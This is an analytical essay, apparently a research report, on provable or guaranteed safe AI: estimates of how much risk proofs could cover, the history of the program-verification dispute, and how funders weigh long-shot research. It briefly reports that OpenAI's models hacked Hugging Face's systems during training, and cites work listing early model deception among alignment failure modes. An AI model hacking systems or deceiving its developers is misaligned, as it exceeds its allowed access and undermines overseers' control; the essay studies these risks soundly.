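There is reason to think k is large, because some of the most consequential uses are rare or produce no artifact. In the March report, Anthropic found that the share of its developer traffic devoted to automated trading and market operations had at least doubled in three months. Even flawless code can carry out a ruinous decision to trade. In research, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, although the scientists surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

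An AI system can also cause harm while it works, and a proof about its finished code doesn't cover that. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face's systems.

But k could also be small, because software is copied. A flaw in a widely used library reaches every machine that runs it, whereas a bad recipe affects one meal. Nearly all conversations and programs carry no risk of catastrophe, so for catastrophes k depends on a few extreme uses, such as code that controls a power grid or advice to someone designing a virus. Usage reports don't count those uses separately.

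### A coverage estimate

The figures below are illustrative guesses. Each percentage is a share of risk, not of use, and each row is conditional on the ones above it.

| Term | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk that passes through checkable outputs | 10% | 60% |
| Share of that with a usable specification | 10% | 50% |
| Share of that where people adopt the proof requirement | 5% | 50% |
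| Risk covered | 0.05% | 15% |

In the top row, someone who expects most harm to come from persuasion, concentrated power or developers who refuse any checks would choose the low case. Someone who worries mainly about attacks on software and faulty or sabotaged code would choose the high case.

A usable specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones that would cause harm. In the tests by Misu and colleagues, even the best agent wrote adequate specifications for fewer than half of the harder short programs. Large systems are harder to specify, which favours a lower estimate of how much high-stakes AI use can be checked. But preventing a catastrophe may require specifying only a few narrow properties, such as that no unsigned message reaches the pumps.

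The adoption estimate has the least evidence behind it. The low case assumes that only organisations that would bear the losses themselves pay for proofs. Reaching 50% adoption would probably take a law, or pressure from insurers and large customers.

The high case is 300 times the low one. Adoption accounts for a factor of ten, the share of risk for six, and specifications for five, so the range would still be 30-fold if the adoption rate were known exactly.

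As with the six-term product, multiplying averages is misleading if the terms depend on one another. If the organisations that tend to have usable specifications, such as operators of critical infrastructure, are also the most likely to adopt proofs, multiplying the averages understates the coverage.

Proofs may also remove less risk than they cover, because attackers have other ways in and the proofs may not be ready in time. If the total risk of catastrophe were 10%, proofs would reduce it by at most 1.5 percentage points in the high case and at most 0.005 percentage points in the low case.

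### Restructured work and broader decisions

The share of high-stakes AI use that produces something checkable could grow because people can't read everything that AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all of their agents' output. A program can check a certificate without taking up employees' time, so companies have a reason to reorganise work until more of it comes with something a program can check.

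Johnston and colleagues suggest that software became the leading use of agents partly because it produces verifiable artifacts and divides into modular tasks. Other work could also produce something that can be checked. A bank that asks an AI about each loan could instead have it write a lending rule, with a proof that the rule never lends any one customer more than a set amount. Office work is already moving towards code, at least at OpenAI. The company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex.

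This argument shows a demand for checking, but not necessarily for proofs. The employees Wilmers and colleagues studied responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to see what the agents were doing. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. If monitoring, ordinary tests and reviews by other AI systems satisfy most companies, work could become much easier to check without becoming provable. A proof that the bank's rule stays within its limits also wouldn't show that the rule is a good way to choose borrowers.

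The opposite argument is that people will hand over broader decisions as they come to trust AI. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. Deciding which experiment to run next has no formal specification. Tasks are also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who made a request worth at least eight hours of an experienced person's time rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A longer task usually leaves more choices to the agent, so it needs a longer specification to constrain them.

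Delegation to AI is also spreading beyond programmers. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 189-fold in organisations and 137-fold among individuals, from a small base. In an update on early 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among ChatGPT's fastest-growing workplace tasks. A program can check that a medical record has no blank fields, but it can't check that the record describes the patient accurately.

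Most people haven't delegated nearly this much. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, users tried to automate a whole task in fewer than 10% of conversations. But the data leave out agentic coding and the content of paid developer traffic, where companies are most likely to delegate.

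Both arguments can be right. Suppose checkable outputs carry 4 units of risk today and all other uses carry 6. If companies restructure enough work to triple the risk carried by checkable outputs to 12 units, while broader delegation multiplies the risk from other uses by six to 36, proofs could address three times as much risk as before. But the share of risk they could address would fall from 40% to 25%.

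## How training and research taste shape the ratings

Nobody can measure most of the quantities behind a ranking of provable safety, such as the share of risk that proofs could cover. People therefore rely on judgement, which their training may influence. A problem that looks hard but familiar to someone who has spent 20 years proving programs correct may look hopeless to someone who trains neural networks. The published evidence is consistent with this idea but doesn't confirm it.

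### Who wrote the paper and who answered the survey

Dalrymple and colleagues list their institutions but not their fields, so the table sorts the 17 authors by the work they are best known for. The sorting is our judgement.

| Field | Authors |
|---|---|
| Formal verification | Abate, Barrett, Seshia, Wing |
| Logic and causality | Halpern |
| AI and machine learning | Bengio, Russell, Skalse, Szegedy, Zhao |
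| Cognitive science | Tan, Tenenbaum |
| Physics | Tegmark |
| AI safety organisations and programmes | Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber, Omohundro |

By this count, five of the 17 are best known for work in verification or logic. That is a large share for such a small part of computer science, and it suggests that people who work with proofs are more likely to favor proof-based approaches to AI safety.

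Of the 53 people who took the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 43 answered optional questions about their background. Among those 43, 84% gave their main expertise as machine learning, AI, computer science or engineering, and 7% gave policy or governance. These categories are too broad to show whether the respondents differ from the paper's 17 authors. Barrett and Seshia would also have chosen computer science, and perhaps 12 to 15 of the 17 (71% to 88%) would have fallen into the first group. Any real difference lies within computer science, between people who prove things about systems and people who train them, and the survey counts both together.

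The author list is also a poor sample of verification researchers' views, because people join a paper when they agree with it. Eight of the 17 had already published agendas of this kind, alone or with others, and Hatfield-Dodds declined to join because he disagreed. In the survey, the 12 people who rated verifiable architectures had all chosen provable safety as a field they knew, yet they split into two camps. Because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own areas. They add that the many machine-learning academics may have skewed responses towards topics popular in that field.

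Matching individual ratings to the raters' backgrounds could reveal more than the averages, and could show a sharp divide between fields even in a sample this small. Four of the 12 raters gave the area a 1 or a 2 on tractability. Suppose six of the 12 had trained in verification and six in machine learning. If training made no difference, the chance that all four low marks came from the machine-learning group would be 15 in 495, or about 3%.

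### The quarrel over program proofs

Computer scientists were divided over proofs before AI safety existed as a field. In 1977, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis told a conference on programming languages that attempts to prove programs correct were bound to fail. Their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started the wider dispute.

De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. The author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and others rework it, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. Even then, errors survive. A proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before someone found the flaw. But they thought a proof about a program never goes through this process, because it is so long and dull that nobody will read it. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines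 of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof.

De Millo and colleagues' other objections resemble those that critics now raise against guaranteed safe AI. They argued that people's requirements start out informal, so no proof can cover the step from what they want to a formal specification. They also argued that proofs of small programs would not add up to a proof of a large system, because changing one line can break everything. They pointed out that nobody had verified a working system, such as one that prints real cheques. Dickson made a similar inference in 2024 from the lack of proofs for drones and DNA synthesisers. De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as bridge builders do, rather than perfection.

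The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra responded to the conference version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He wrote that proofs had dramatically increased people's confidence in particular programs, and that the critics had made proofs look unfit for discussion by describing only ugly ones. He also wondered whether the critics were hostile because of their heavy involvement with APL, a programming language with unusually rich expressions, but admitted he was guessing.

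Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) printed 11 letters about De Millo and colleagues' critique of program verification. Nine were broadly favourable, including letters from a business manager, an insurance company employee and a developer of statistical software who preferred getting a slightly faulty program straight away to waiting a year for a flawless one. The two opponents, Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, worked in or close to verification research and defended it. This pattern fits the idea that opinions follow occupation, but three of the favourable letters came from universities and the writers were self-selected. In their reply, De Millo and colleagues dismissed verifiers' testimony as coming from "hardly a disinterested group". Each side was already attributing the other's opinion to its background, but that did not show who was right.

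### What each side counted as knowledge

De Millo and colleagues argued that people know a theorem is true, or that a bridge will stand, because a community has examined and used it. Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and a vote can't decide which. He compared an unproved program to a conjecture, and thought a programmer learns about as much from a few successful test cases as a geometer learns from a few diagrams.

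The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, objected on different grounds. He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure. But a running program is a physical cause of events, and he argued that deduction alone can never guarantee how a physical thing will behave. In the water tank example, the proof covers the modelled tank, so only observation can show whether the real valve shuts.

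Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that physicists also prove theorems about models and use them to predict the world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. According to a colleague he asked, the developers of the verified kernel seL4 test the parts whose correctness the proof assumes, the unverified configurations, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what they intended.

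Some supporters had come close to making the claim that Fetzer attacked. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, had written in 1969 that confidence in a program could one day be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

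Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, recalls Fetzer's argument as a claim that verification is impossible and that the US government should therefore stop funding it. He replies that a specification can be so weak that every program meets it, and the proof then takes one step. This refutes the claim of impossibility, but only with an uninformative proof. Funders needed to know how much assurance a proof adds for its cost, and they could not learn that from a philosophical argument.

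Paulson refers readers to Donald MacKenzie's history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) for an account of both disputes.

### How the predictions turned out

De Millo and colleagues predicted that for real programs "the message will never read 'VERIFIED'". They were wrong, since CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4 are both real programs that have been verified. In 1979 they also complained that there was no objective evidence that proofs worked as well as ordinary testing, and CompCert later provided some. A reader's comment on Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach*, quotes researchers who tested many compilers with randomly generated programs. The errors they found in the other compilers were absent from CompCert's verified part, despite about six years of processor time spent looking.

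Verification researchers also found a way round the problem that nobody reads long proofs. According to a later column in Communications of the ACM, people do have to scrutinise a proof before they believe it, but with modern proof tools they need to scrutinise only the small logical core that checks everything else. Guaranteed safe AI relies on this arrangement.

According to Cook, many people in the 1980s believed that programs could not grow much larger without formal methods, because any of their many bugs might bring a system down. Programs kept growing anyway. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) attributed this to ordinary engineering: careful management of design reviews, targeted tests, and the steady removal of errors from products already in use. AcaWiki's summary of the paper gives its estimate of 1 to 10 correctable errors in every 1,000 lines of professional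 code. At that rate, a system of 10 million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors, yet such systems worked. The summary also reports that software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths connected with dependence on computers.

The specialists were closer to the truth about what people could prove, and the critics about how badly people needed proofs. Two predictions are a small sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Verification researchers know their tools, but predicting how often unverified software will cause a disaster requires knowledge of the world outside their field. Similarly, a verification researcher today may be well placed to judge whether a bound will be informative, while a machine-learning researcher may know more about whether ordinary training will keep models safe. A ranking of provable safety depends on both judgements, and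 few people have expertise in both fields.

Hoare's evidence came mostly from accidents, which developers could investigate and correct afterwards. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI fear attackers who search for rare flaws, and failures that nobody can correct. A machine-learning researcher who points to the good record of tested software is therefore citing evidence that doesn't carry over directly to AI.

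### Three explanations and what each predicts

If verification researchers do rate provable safety more highly, there are at least three possible reasons. They may know more about what is feasible. People who already believed in proofs may have been more likely to enter the field. Or verification researchers may enjoy working with proofs and so overrate research that uses proofs. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but following people as they change fields could.

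| Explanation | Someone who enters verification | Someone who leaves it | Ratings of unrelated work that uses proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The rating changes as they learn the tools | The rating stays about the same | No particular pattern |
| Selection | The rating was high before they entered | The rating fell before they left | No particular pattern |
| Preference for a style | The rating was high, whatever the evidence on feasibility | The rating follows what they now enjoy | High as well |

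For example, Szegedy was known for his work on neural networks before he published a 2020 agenda that Dalrymple and colleagues count as an early form of guaranteed safe AI. His publications alone don't show whether he thought proofs were hopeless until he learned about them, which would support the expertise explanation, or had always liked the idea, which would support the selection explanation.

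Researchers who change their rating after a move may have gained expertise, or they may have adopted their new colleagues' opinions without good evidence. To help distinguish the two, researchers from both fields could estimate the chance that a named component will have a complete proof by a given date. Specialists' estimates should be more accurate than outsiders' if they have real expertise, but too optimistic and no more accurate than outsiders' if they are only enthusiastic.

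For the paper's authors, selection is the explanation with the most direct support, given their earlier agendas and Hatfield-Dodds's refusal. The survey offers weaker evidence that its respondents, most of whom were not verification specialists, preferred their own style of research. They tended to rate theoretical areas low, and nine of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising are about evaluation, detection or monitoring. Experimenters who favoured their own kind of work would produce this result, but so would impartial people who had correctly concluded that experiments are more useful now.

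Preferences may also reflect beliefs about what a proof is for. The editor who introduced a reprint of a paper by De Millo and colleagues observed that a person's philosophy of mathematics can shape their view of program verification. Lipton still holds that a proof should explain why something is true and help people discover more. By that standard, a certificate that only a machine can read is a poor proof. But whether the certificate teaches anyone anything hardly matters to someone who wants to keep a dangerous output from being released.

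### People who changed their minds

Maurer changed his mind while staying in the field. In his 1979 letter he wrote that he and most of his colleagues had once treated software correctness as entirely a matter of proof, and that this view had been obsolete for at least two years. He now separated whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what users want, and said that programmers usually find more errors of the second kind. He could prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not worth the money. His work had taught him that such a proof was possible but would cover little, as the expertise explanation predicts.

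Hoare's views changed more. In 1995 he partly withdrew his 1969 hopes, writing that the world "just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problems" his research was meant to solve. His reason concerned the need for proofs, not their feasibility. In the abstract of his 1996 paper, he still credits formal methods with providing a framework for understanding good practice, but gives them only a small direct role in large programs.

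Others have changed their views less. In a later comment on his 1979 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport grants that the critics made some excellent observations and that his own side had many naive supporters, but he still thinks their conclusions about verification were wrong. Lipton wrote in 2019 that he had mixed feelings about the paper Lamport was answering, and asked whether he and his co-authors had missed the point. He still asks who proves that the specification is correct, but his defence is milder than the paper, stressing what good proofs should do more than the claim that verification must fail.

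A researcher's discipline doesn't determine their opinion. Bengio made his name in machine learning and now works on bounds for the probability of harm because, he says, he fears AI systems that are confidently wrong about the harm they could do. Conversely, the researcher who largely sided with Hatfield-Dodds against Ammann had studied program synthesis, which is close to verification. Dalrymple has changed what he wants his method for, but he still thinks it is feasible.

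These cases matter more than their number suggests, because selection makes some opinions more informative than others. Suppose a field attracts mostly believers, so that 90% of its members would praise its approach if it worked and 80% would praise it if it didn't. A funder who starts at 50% should rise only to about 53% after hearing one member's praise, but fall to about 33% after hearing one member's doubts, because doubters are twice as common when the approach fails. So Hoare's doubts about the need for proofs should count for more than an outsider's. Support from a machine-learning researcher such as Bengio should likewise count for more than support from someone whose career was already in verification, but his reasons concern how dangerous AI could be, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate world model.

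## How funders weigh a small chance of a large success

Even if verification and machine-learning researchers agreed that provable safety had a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe, funders would still have to decide whether that chance was worth paying for. Some seek out such chances, while others with the same beliefs decline to fund them for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Two traditions of paying for long shots

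Hits-based giving means funding projects that will probably fail, because a few large successes can make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in a 2016 essay, which said the organization was open to funding work that is "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value is high enough. It would regard a $1 million grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky's evidence was mostly historical, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. These cases show that large successes happen, but they don't show how many projects failed for each success.

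Karnofsky did not want to require strong evidence, expert consensus or a full written justification, because ideas with all three usually have funding already. But he would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him. Provable safety does have some expert support, since the specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed were sharply split over it. A hits-based funder might prefer that split to a panel of twelve mildly positive raters.

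The other tradition comes from the US defence research agency ARPA, now DARPA, which funded the network that preceded the internet. The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) describes how ministers copied the model with an £800 million commitment, expecting most programmes to miss their ambitious aims. Each programme has one manager, who stays for three to five years and can start and stop projects without ministers' approval. In the government's example, an engineer with an idea for a flying personal vehicle gets £50,000 within weeks to write a proposal, then £20 million over five years. Each of her funding decisions needs only two approvals.

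ARIA has three criteria for a programme. It should change people's perception of what is possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. None of them requires success to be likely.

### Why the small number decides

Suppose two projects cost the same. The long shot has a 2% chance of producing 1,000 units of benefit, and the safer project has an 80% chance of producing 20. The long shot has the higher expected value, at 20 units compared with 16. If its true chance of success is 0.5%, its expected value is only 5. The two projects have equal expected value when the long shot's chance is 1.6%.

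An error of 1.5 percentage points in the riskier project's chance of success has reversed the ranking. The same error in the safer project's chance would change its expected value by only 0.3 units. An estimate of expected value is off by the same factor as the probability it uses, and a small probability can easily be wrong by a factor of four.

Small probabilities are also the hardest to check. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a 2% success rate takes about 150 comparable programmes without a success, and nobody has run 150 programmes like ARIA's. Funders therefore have to estimate the chance of each step and multiply. If six steps must all succeed, a 52% chance at each gives about 2% overall, while a 41% chance gives about 0.5%. Few people could confidently say whether the chance that developers adopt a proof requirement is 52% or 41%.

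Being unsure of the probability is not in itself a reason to decline. If 0.5% and 3.5% are equally likely to be the true chance, the average is 2% and the long shot is still worth 20. Uncertainty becomes a problem when the errors lean one way. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants.

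Possible harm also lowers a project's expected value. If the long shot has a 3% chance of leading people to trust a flawed guarantee, and that would do 500 units of harm, its expected value falls from 20 to 5, the same as if it had no such risk but only a 0.5% chance of success.

A programme of ARIA's size costs roughly $80 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of saving a year's world output would justify the cost. The same is true of almost any other serious work on AI safety, so the stakes alone don't settle how to rank provable safety against other approaches.

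### The optimiser's curse

Decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimate will tend to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 but gets zero. Smith and Winkler (2007) revised some of their simulated figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

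The curse affects a single funder's staff when they compare many long shots and choose the most exciting, and it also arises across funders. If three funders independently assess the same programme and the most optimistic one pays for it, that funder's estimate will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high. ARIA is the only funder to have backed provable safety on this scale. That is consistent with the field being good and neglected, but also with ARIA having made the most generous estimate. Karnofsky warns of the second possibility in his essay, where he says a funder may be taking on work that others declined for good reasons.

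The standard correction is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper from a year later use. It pulls each estimate towards the average for comparable projects, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. Let m be that average, v the typical spread of true values around it, and e the typical error of the estimate. For bell-shaped distributions,

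corrected value = m + (estimate − m) × v² / (v² + e²)

In the table, m is 5, and the estimates are those from the example above.

| Project | Estimate | Typical error (e) | Corrected value if v = 5 | Corrected value if v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 20 | 10 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| Safer project | 16 | 2 | 14.5 | 15.9 |

If projects differ little in true value, an estimate of 20 for the long shot is probably a mistake, and the safer project ranks higher. The long shot stays ahead if projects differ a lot (a large v), as believers in hits-based giving expect, since they think a few projects do most of the good. Two funders can therefore agree on the raw estimate for provable safety and still rank it differently, because they disagree about how unusual large successes are.

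### Whether the bets fail together

A funder with fifty independent bets, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If all fifty depend on one shared assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, that chance is 2%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. The difference in probability matters for AI safety because the second method that prevents a catastrophe adds much less than the first.

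Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged seven safety techniques against seven failure modes to see which techniques would fail together. Three methods that fit easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker supervisor) shared five of these failure modes, including early deception by the model and sudden jumps in capability. "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act, clearly avoided four. Its main weakness was that it would probably be less capable than its rivals, which would give developers a reason not to use it. Dung and Mai based these judgements on theory and call them exploratory.

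They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different cases from existing methods to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. Suppose ordinary methods have a 70% chance of being enough. Another method of the same kind might work half the time overall but only 2% of the time when the others fail, so it adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success. A guarantee with a 10% chance of working when the others fail adds 3 points, five times as much.

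The advantage shrinks if the guarantee depends on help from AI systems that ordinary methods have failed to align. If that reduces the 10% chance to 2%, the guarantee is worth no more than the extra ordinary method. Dung and Mai add that a mathematical guarantee can fail because its formal statement is too narrow, or because nobody uses a safe system that performs worse. Neither problem is among the five failures that the three common methods share, which is some reason to fund both approaches.

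### Identical beliefs, different rankings

Two funders can reach different decisions on the same grant only because their budgets differ in size. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) considers how high a grant's expected value must be before a funder should make it. The answer depends on what else the money could buy, and a funder with a large budget uses up the best options and is left with weaker ones.

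Suppose both funders believe that empirical work returns 3 units per $1 million for the first $50 million, 2 for the next $50 million, and 1 after that. They also believe that a $50 million programme on provable safety returns 1.5 units per $1 million. A funder with $50 million spends it all on empirical work and calls provable safety marginal. A funder with $150 million spends $100 million on empirical work and the remaining $50 million on provable safety, which returns more than further empirical work would.

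Funders also consider what others are spending. Karnofsky's essay advises them to hesitate before funding anything that looks like a natural fit for another funder. Once ARIA had committed £59 million, even a philanthropist who fully agreed with ARIA had less reason to add to it.

Funders also count different benefits. ARIA looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, while a philanthropist concerned with catastrophes may give a cheaper electricity grid no weight. If the long shot also has a 40% chance of producing tools worth 50 units to the economy, the agency values the programme at 40 units and the philanthropist still values it at 20. If the chance of preventing a catastrophe is really 0.5%, those values fall to 25 and 5, and only the agency would still choose the programme over the safer project.

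Public money has taken more risk than private money on provable safety, though one might expect the opposite. Coefficient Giving argues that governments must justify their decisions to voters, which leaves unproven ideas to philanthropists, and IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) cites studies in which US federal funding decisions stayed risk-averse even under a mandate to support innovation. The design of the UK's ARIA is a plausible explanation for why provable safety was an exception. The government planned to exempt the agency from procurement rules and freedom of information requests, while keeping an annual audit. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* also warns publicly that many of the people it funds will miss their targets.

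Dung and Mai give another reason for public funders to go first. Companies in a race are unlikely to accept a safe system that performs worse, while a publicly funded project with large resources is under less pressure to match its rivals.

### Paying in stages

A funder who can stop early pays much less on average for the same chance of success. Suppose the long shot costs £60 million in total, but the funder can tell after spending £6 million whether the programme is hopeless. One programme in ten passes this test, and a fifth of those succeed, which gives the same 2% chance overall. On average the funder spends 6 + 0.1 × 54 = £11.4 million. If only one programme in 40 passes, the true chance is 0.5% and the average is about £7.4 million.

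| Way of paying | Units per £1 million if the chance is 2% | Units per £1 million if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Commit £60 million at the start | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Spend £6 million, then decide | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| Safer project, £60 million | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With staged funding, the long shot beats the safer project even if its chance of success is only a quarter of what the funder estimated. Someone who must commit everything at once will therefore rank the programme differently from someone who can stop partway, even if they hold the same beliefs about it.

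ARPA-style agencies rely on being able to stop projects early. The UK government's statement describes US practice as seed grants of $50,000 to $1 million for three to nine months, with larger sums for a small fraction of them. Open Philanthropy's planning grants of up to six months for "moonshots" had a similar purpose. But the option to stop helps only if someone thinks of using it, and before ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award, it hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could stop so late. Short grants also make it harder for researchers to hire, because few good engineers will leave a job for a six-month trial. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence.

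Prizes go further, because the funder pays only for success and competitors must estimate their own chances. The government's statement, drawing on a report by the innovation charity Nesta, recommends them where success criteria are clear and enough teams can compete. Provable safety meets the first condition unusually well, since a proof checker can judge entries once someone has written the specification. It meets the second less well, because few teams can do the work and fewer can afford to do it unpaid. For such cases, the government suggested combining a small grant with a prize.

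All of this depends on an early test that separates good programmes from hopeless ones. If half the hopeless programmes also passed, the average cost at a 2% chance would rise to about £36 million and the return would fall to 0.56.

### Slow feedback

Critics of long shots doubt that such tests exist. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, was sympathetic to the approach but offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out his proposed study of its record. Such a study could take decades, and for existential risk it may never be possible, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no evidence of who prevented it.

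Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had changed his mind about how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops, and accepted that judgement calls unavoidably drive hits-based philanthropy. Coefficient Giving partly addresses this by having staff forecast each grant's odds of success and tracking the results. This can show whether their 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time, but it can hardly test forecasts of 0.5%, because 200 such grants would be expected to produce only one success. Coefficient Giving also declines projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. Success is hard to define for a world model of society, but not for a verified program.

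ARIA splits its work between theory and infrastructure, which it calls "long-horizon technical bets", and application teams that use current methods on real systems. The applications give fast feedback, but mostly about the easier part of the original goal. O'Brien and colleagues' two-year test of tractability also favours work that can show results soon.

### Results that should change a funder's mind

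An intermediate result is informative to the extent that it is more likely in a programme that will reach its main goal than in one that won't. The figures below are invented and start from a 2% chance that a programme will eventually produce a working gatekeeper for powerful AI.

| Intermediate result | Chance of it if the programme will succeed | Chance of it if it won't | Revised estimate if it happens | Revised estimate if it doesn't |
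|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified firewall in regular use | 95% | 85% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| A power-grid controller with an informative bound | 50% | 5% | 17% | 1.1% |

If the firewall succeeds, the long shot's estimated chance of success will barely change, because the firewall would probably have succeeded anyway. If it fails, the estimate would fall below 1.6%, the level at which the long shot beats the safer project. The grid controller is the better test, since its success would raise the estimate more than eightfold. A funder who wants a gatekeeper should therefore pay for at least one hard demonstration early, even though it will probably fail. Funders who want secure software can judge the firewall on its own merits.

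For the larger goal, three results would justify continuing:

- A controller for a real grid or supply chain keeps its bound through a year of operation without rejecting most useful actions.
- Separate teams write specifications for the same system, and outside auditors looking for dangerous gaps find fewer in each round.
- An operator keeps paying for a verified system after the grant ends.

The case for stopping would be strong if, over several rounds of work, proofs became much easier to produce but specifying and auditing each component still took as many human hours. It would also be strong if attackers broke into verified systems through gaps in the models about as often as they broke into ordinary systems. In both cases, the easier part of the work would have improved without helping the part that limits the guarantee.

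A funder may also stop because the work no longer needs the money, as ARIA did with its award. ARIA's third criterion for a programme covers this case.

Funders should set such thresholds before the results arrive. Under the ARPA model, the manager who designed a programme around their own vision has the most power to stop it, and a manager who has spent three years on an idea can usually find a reason to continue it.
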